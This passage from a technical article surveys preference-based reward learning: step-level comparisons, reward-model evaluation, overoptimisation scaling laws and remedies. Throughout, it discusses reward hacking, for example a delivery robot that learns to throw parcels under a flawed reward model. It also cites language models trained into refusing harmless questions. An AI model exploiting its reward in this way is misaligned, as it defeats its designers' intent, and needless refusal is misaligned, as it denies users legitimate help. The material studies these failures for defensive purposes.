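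$$P(a\succ b\mid s)=\frac{\pi(a\mid s)^{\alpha}}{\pi(a\mid s)^{\alpha}+\pi(b\mid s)^{\alpha}}$$

If $\alpha=1$ and the policy sidesteps with probability 0.6 and goes straight on with probability 0.2, the method predicts that people will prefer the sidestep $0.6/(0.6+0.2)=75\%$ of the time. For whole runs, it multiplies the probabilities of all the actions in each run and puts the two products into the same formula.

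Khorasani and colleagues proved that step comparisons can lead to the optimal policy for an agent that gets a bonus for varying its actions. The proof assumes that raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, with each action's long-run value as its score, and that all pairs of actions are equally common. At the minimum of the loss, every predicted probability matches the raters' actual one. This determines the ratio between any two action probabilities. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, only one policy fits. But the rater has to do the credit assignment by working out what a single move will eventually lead to.

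No experiment in the paper combined comparisons of steps with comparisons of whole runs. On six control tasks, a program generated the step comparisons from values learned with the true reward, and in a small grid world, simulated raters compared whole runs. The research supports the idea of a shared loss, but doesn't show how to divide a budget of questions between steps and whole runs.

*Solving the Granularity Mismatch* (2025) combines comparisons of whole runs, groups of steps and single decisions for language-model agents, and builds them from expert runs. To compare single decisions, the system returns to a point in the expert's run, lets the agent choose its own action and finish the task, and treats the expert's continuation as preferred. This requires no judgements from raters, but it takes up to 20 new continuations for a 20-step expert run, and the task must be able to restart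 from any point.

People who supervise a robot can provide step-level information by taking over when it goes wrong. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) treats the corrected path as better than the one the robot had planned, both as a whole and at matching timesteps. The timestep comparisons can locate a mistake that an average over the whole path would hide. They could also be misleading, since a robot that detours around flowers to reach a door may at some moments be further from the door than one heading into the flowers. *Tell me why* (2024) instead has raters add step-level explanations to their preferences between segments.

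### What each method costs

Training the policy directly from comparisons doesn't by itself solve credit assignment. In contrastive preference learning, for example, when a person prefers a clip, training favours every action in it. SP3O, from Assmus and colleagues, uses whole segments consistently, but it needs new rollouts and several votes on each pair.

The methods' experiments used very different numbers of answers:

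| Method | Answers per training run | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| PAWS | 50 or 500 simulated, or 50 human | Recordings that include good behaviour |
| Gao and colleagues | 100 or 200 simulated, or 200 human | An expert demonstration and a meaningful measure of distance |
| Verma and Metcalf | 100 to 10,000 simulated | Continued practice and a model that predicts the next state |
| Khorasani and colleagues, grid world | Up to 50 million simulated | New rollouts |
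| SP3O, main robot experiment | About 11 million simulated | New rollouts |

The figure for Khorasani and colleagues comes from their listed settings of 100,000 queries and 500 votes per query. They also tried fewer votes, down to one per query on a larger grid. Answers from a program take almost no effort to collect, so neither total shows the minimum the method needs.

### Choosing an approach

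An ordinary reward model is a reasonable start for short clips of even quality. If a one-second clip shows only steady walking, sharing the credit equally among its steps does little harm. If the recordings are fixed, PAWS is worth comparing with step updates, since both can use the same trained network.

PAWS is poorly suited to long clips that mix different behaviours. The designer can first cut these clips where the behaviour changes, so that the walk and the dropped parcel are in different segments, and have raters judge each piece separately. When a piece makes no sense alone, raters can watch the whole clip and mark the moment that decided their answer. This takes extra time, but one mark on a 64-step clip can rule out most of the possible explanations for the answer. Direct comparisons of two actions suit decisions whose consequences raters understand, such as whether to cross the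 flower bed.

With a small fixed dataset, I would start with plain imitation as a baseline, because several preference methods failed to beat it with 50 comparisons. PAWS beat it on average, and might do even better with a larger effective sample size. In its developers' tests on three tasks, an effective sample size of 10% worked best with 500 comparisons, but a considerably larger one worked best with 50. If someone can demonstrate the task, Gao and colleagues' weights are a good alternative, as long as the designer checks how much weight serious mistakes receive.

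If the designer can keep querying raters, they can ask about the ambiguity directly. They can train several reward models and look for moves that the models score differently even though they give the clips the same totals. New queries should then combine those moves in different proportions, as clip C did with sidesteps. Verma and Metcalf's method also suits this setting because it keeps learning from new behaviour, but its assumption about what raters notice needs testing with people first.

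## Testing the learned reward while the policy optimises it

Designers usually check a reward model by measuring its accuracy on held-out comparisons, which people have judged but which are not used in training. High accuracy shows that the model can predict raters' choices between clips like those in the dataset. But the policy moves towards whatever behaviour scores highest, which may be behaviour that no rater has seen.

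Suppose the delivery robot's reward model predicts 950 of 1,000 held-out answers correctly. In two of the pairs, one robot throws its parcel over the flower bed towards the door. The reward model has learned to reward parcels for approaching the door quickly, so it gives a throw 6 points and a careful walk 3. It gets both pairs wrong, but correcting them would raise its accuracy only from 95% to 95.2%.

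The mistake matters much more once a policy trains on these scores. With the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy $\pi_0$, the best policy chooses behaviour $b$ with probability

$$\pi(b)\propto\pi_0(b)\,e^{r(b)/\lambda}$$

where $r(b)$ is the score and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the starting policy throws the parcel 0.1% of the time and everything else it does scores 3, the result is:

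| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Share of throws after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 0.5 | 29% |
| 0.3 | 96% |

With the weakest penalty, nearly every delivery is now a throw, and the reward model is wrong whenever it compares a throw with a walk.

### What accuracy can predict

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the policy's performance. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the answers reversed, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies. The rank correlation between a copy's accuracy and the resulting performance was 0.61 for reinforcement learning and 0.75 for *best-of-n* selection, in which a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks one. Reward models with similar accuracy sometimes produced very different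 policies. For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicted performance better when the test pairs compared a very good response with a middling one, probably because a trained policy produces more good responses.

Evidence from human raters is more favourable to accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures and found that accuracy on human preferences best predicted the scores that the finished language models received from people's preferences. A reward model's lower scores also seemed to predict more than its average, which makes sense if a policy can exploit a single weak area.

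Accuracy seems most useful for rejecting bad reward models. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. Performance dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different prompts, so a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee that a reward model suits a particular policy.

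Earlier work cited in *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) showed that a reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still be hard for a policy to learn from. If it scores a poor response at 1.00 and an excellent one at 1.01, the difference is too small to change the policy much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) therefore measures both how accurate the scores are and how much they vary across the policy's own responses.

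### Training new policies on a finished reward

A policy can perform well even if its final reward model is poor, because it learned from earlier versions of that model. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested for this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) by freezing finished reward models and training new, randomly initialised policies on them. They used only simulated raters.

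On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, each reward model learned from 2,000 comparisons of 50-step segments, collected over 50 rounds. The researchers kept the number of comparisons fixed and varied how long the original policy trained, with budgets that included 1 million and 8 million steps. For each budget, they trained ten reward models, then five new policies on each model. Longer training improved the original policies but made the new ones worse. With 8 million steps, most of the recorded clips showed good running, so the reward models probably learned little about how to score a policy that can't yet run well.

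The second task was a 20-by-20 grid divided into two rooms, with a gap two squares wide between them. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room, and each reward model learned from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step segments. Over 20 runs, some new policies did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. The original policies had rarely visited the outside room, and the reward models sometimes wrongly gave its squares very high scores.

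When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward models, these false high scores shrank and every new policy did at least as well as the original. The original policies did about equally well with one reward model or five, so only training new policies revealed the difference. On a simpler 10-by-10 grid, however, training the new policies for longer did not make them worse.

Later results, also with simulated raters, are mixed but more encouraging. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new policies usually did slightly worse than the originals on a two-legged walking task, and sometimes better on a four-legged one. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill used comparisons to correct flawed hand-written rewards. New policies trained on the corrected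 rewards were nearly optimal at controlling traffic, a pandemic and blood glucose.

Longer training improved the pandemic policy further but eventually made the glucose policy worse. The researchers recommend training a new policy for as many steps as they used while correcting the reward. This is sensible advice for reusing a reward, but the corrected glucose reward still contains an error that a policy can exploit if it is trained for longer.

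### Overoptimisation curves

*Overoptimisation* means training a policy so hard on a learned reward that the behaviour people wanted gets worse. It rarely shows in the training reward. Lambert describes how a run can look healthy because that reward keeps climbing, while separate evaluations peak and then decline.

The early measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the simulated rater, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They measured how far the policy had moved with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares its output probabilities with those of the starting policy. With $d=\sqrt{\text{KL}}$, these formulas fitted the true improvement:

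$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and the method. If $a=1$ and $b=0.25$ for best-of-n, quality peaks at $d=2$, which is equivalent to choosing the best of about 147 responses. By $d=4$, the improvement is gone.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models hardly beat chance. Gao, Schulman and Hilton also showed that independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the decline. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus such noise, quality would rise more slowly than the score but would never fall.

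A 2026 result describes how much improvement a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that in a simplified model

$$\text{improvement}\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of response quality, $K$ the limit on KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If $p=1$, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons raises the ceiling from 3.9 to 4.45 standard deviations, or by 14%. The useful KL limit rises from 7.6 to 9.9. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only slightly more optimisation.

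In experiments with 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons, the best improvement grew roughly as the theory predicts, even when noise reversed 33.6% of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted responses that a language model had already written, so they have not yet tested the rule on a trained policy or with human labels. Designers can't reuse one method's KL limit for another, because reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar effect.

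### What the remedies leave unsolved

The most common remedy is the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Gao, Schulman and Hilton left it out of most of their experiments. When they added it, it acted like early stopping, in that the policy stopped moving sooner but was no better at a given distance from the starting policy. They caution that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty also doesn't distinguish rare bad behaviour from rare good behaviour. In the parcel example, a clever new route would be as hard to learn as a throw if both had the same starting probability and score.

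Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, report that a stronger penalty in one training stage made language models exploit a reward model more in the next. The evidence is weak, because they tested only three penalty strengths and the gap they used to measure exploitation was negative for most of training. In one setting the gap reached −3 million, probably because the calculation divided by an initial accuracy close to zero.

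Another penalty, used in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) for best-of-n selection, subtracts a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from each response's score. This discourages choosing responses unlike the training data, but it also puts good unfamiliar responses at a disadvantage and doesn't correct mistakes about familiar responses.

Conservative ensembles estimate uncertainty from the disagreement between several reward models. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the common ways to combine their scores are limits or approximations of one formula. For $n$ models with scores $r_i$, it is

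$$\tilde r=-\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{-r_i/\lambda}\Big)$$

Suppose three models score a throw at 9, 8 and 1, and all score a walk at 3. With a very large $\lambda$, the throw gets the average score, 6, and beats the walk. With $\lambda$ close to zero it gets the lowest score, 1, and with $\lambda=1$ it gets 2.1, so the walk wins in both cases. But if all three models score the throw at 6, it gets 6 whatever $\lambda$ is. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which policies exploited errors that every member of an ensemble shared.

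The paper's own method needs only one reward model. It gives less weight to a response if a small change to the reward model's last layer would flip whether training makes that response more or less likely. In tests with simulated raters, this method gave the best results in most settings. It offers little protection when the reward model is confidently wrong.

A separately trained reward model can sometimes expose such an error. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes language models that learned to refuse harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training gave these refusals positive scores, while a second one gave them negative scores. This check works only if the second model doesn't share the first one's mistake.

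Fresh labels can correct shared mistakes if raters recognise them. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a small language model for four rounds, each using simulated comparisons of the latest policy's responses. In the first round, quality collapsed once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. By the fourth round, quality stayed above the collapsed level at similar distances. Keeping the comparisons from every round worked best.

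Most of the benefit came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation always remained. Restarting the policy from the original language model each round was most reliable. Policies carried over from the previous round did not recover after overoptimising. New labels can therefore correct a reward model's mistakes without correcting a policy that has already trained on them.

The choice of fresh pairs also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method for correcting rewards compared the current policy's runs with those of a reference policy. When the simulated rater preferred the lower-scoring run, the method favoured lowering the rejected run's score over raising the preferred run's score. An untrained reference policy worked about as well as a sensible one, but replacing half of the comparisons with pairs from the current policy alone made learning less efficient and less stable.

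Early stopping requires a measure of quality that the policy isn't training on, such as human comparisons between saved versions of the policy. Stopping when measured quality peaks limits further damage, but the policy keeps any bad behaviour it learned before then. Average quality can also keep rising while a rare, serious failure becomes more common.

### Noise, disagreement and shared bias

The 2017 system assumed that 10% of answers were random, which accounts only for accidental errors. B-Pref's simulated raters make more kinds of error. They can choose according to Bradley–Terry probabilities, reverse a fixed share of answers, skip pairs in which both clips are poor, call close pairs equal or give more weight to the end of a clip. Collecting more answers reduces the effect of random choices and reversals. Skipping poor pairs leaves the reward model without evidence about which failures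 are worst. Collecting more answers doesn't correct the extra weight on the end of a clip, because every new answer has the same bias.

The difference is clear when several people judge the same pair and the majority decides. In one case below, each rater has an independent 30% chance of making a mistake. In the other, the camera angle misleads each rater 60% of the time.

| Raters per pair | Majority wrong, independent slips | Majority wrong, misleading camera |
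|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 60% |
| 9 | 10% | 73% |
| 25 | 2% | 85% |

Even independent rating errors can distort a reward model that doesn't account for them. Suppose raters would prefer the better clip 95% of the time in one pair and 60% in another, but 20% of all answers are reversed. The observed rates are then 77% and 56%, so the score gaps shrink from 2.94 and 0.41 to 1.21 and 0.24. The clips keep their order, but the larger gap shrinks proportionally more, and collecting more data doesn't correct this. Training a robot on these scores would penalise serious mistakes too little relative to small delays. Including the error rate in the formula, as the 2017 system did, corrects the distortion if the rate is right.

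Graded answers could show how strongly a rater prefers one clip to another, but the scale has to measure the difference between the two clips. In *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cao, Wong and Lin (2020) reported higher rewards with graded answers from a simulated rater than with plain choices. But the simulated rater based its grade only on the preferred clip's reward. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, two clips with rewards of 0.95 and 0.94 would get a grade of 0.975, almost the strongest possible. People asked how much better one clip was would probably call them nearly equal.

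Raters sometimes disagree because they want different things, not because they make errors. If half want a fast robot and half a cautious one, more answers will measure their average preference precisely, but the resulting robot may suit neither group. Kim and Choi gave each simulated user a separate reward model and used policies trained for some users as starting points for others. With 12 users who wanted a simulated runner to move at different speeds, this raised average satisfaction from 0.34 to 0.51 when answers were free of error, and from 0.31 to 0.39 with B-Pref's errors. Separate reward models require knowing who gave each answer, so designers should record this from the start.

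### A sequence of tests

These tests go from the labels to the finished behaviour. The labels come first because later tests use them to judge the reward model.

| Test | What failure looks like | What to revisit |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat some labels | Raters change their own answers, or give steady answers that contradict each other | Instructions and clip length, or whose preferences to follow |
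| Re-rate the same rollouts at another clip length | Answers differ more between lengths than between raters at one length | Clip length and where to cut |
| Compare fresh clips from the current policy | The reward model is much less accurate than on held-out pairs, or people prefer an older policy that it scores lower | Which clips to query and when, and how long to train |
| Retrain from scratch | New policies fail, or results vary widely between runs | Coverage of early and poor behaviour, ensembles and episode endings |
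| Have people review full episodes | They find failures that never appeared in clips | What raters can see, the horizon and credit assignment |

Low accuracy on fresh clips suggests a fault in the reward model only if people agree with each other about which clip in each pair is better. A fix can create new problems, so the designer should repeat any tests it might affect.

### One project from labels to full episodes

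The numbers in this example are invented. A team trains the delivery robot on 3,000 answers comparing 2-second clips, and the reward model predicts 84% of held-out answers. Raters choose the worse clip about 8% of the time, so even a perfect model would match about 92% of their answers.

**Repeat labels.** The team shows 300 pairs to the same raters again a week later, and also to a second group. Raters repeat their own answers 90% of the time and agree with others 86% of the time. On 60 pairs that compare a long detour with a short cut across the corner of the flower bed, they repeat their own answers 92% of the time but agree with others only 60% of the time. Raters have firm, conflicting views about short cuts, so more labels won't resolve the disagreement. The garden's owner rules out short cuts, so the team rewrites the instructions and relabels the affected pairs.

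**Another clip length.** New raters judge 200 pairs of moments, some watching 2-second clips and others 6-second clips. Raters disagree on 14% of pairs when they see the same length and 25% when they see different lengths. Many of the answers that change with length involve a robot backing out of a corner, which looks like a retreat in the 2-second clips. With 4-second clips, disagreement with the 6-second answers falls to 15%, so the team uses 4 seconds for new queries and replaces the old answers about corners.

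After more training, the reward model is right on only 63% of 200 new pairs from the current policy, although raters agree with each other on 85% of them. The team also compares the current policy with the previous day's. The reward model scores the current policy higher in 88% of pairs, but people prefer it in only 38%, because the robot has started throwing parcels. The team returns to the older policy, adds 500 comparisons that include throws, and keeps the earlier answers that are still valid. In the next test, the reward model is right on 81% of new pairs.

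**Retraining.** The original policy now makes 93% of its deliveries without visible damage. The team freezes the reward model and uses it to train five new policies. Three succeed at least 90% of the time, but the other two succeed 6% and 11% of the time and mostly circle near the gate. A constant-reward test rules out a leak from the episode endings. The dataset contains few clips of robots circling, so the team adds 300 comparisons of circling with leaving the gate and averages three reward models. Five more policies all succeed at least 89% of the time, and doubling their training time doesn't make them worse.

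Two people watch 100 complete deliveries and open the parcels. Seven contain glass broken against a kerb, the failure that the overhead video hides. The team adds the impact warning to the raters' display, collects new comparisons and repeats the fresh-comparison and retraining tests. Nothing breaks in the next 100 deliveries, but a robot that broke 3% of its parcels would still have about a 5% chance of achieving this. The team needs about 300 deliveries in a row without a breakage to rule out a rate of 1% with the same confidence.
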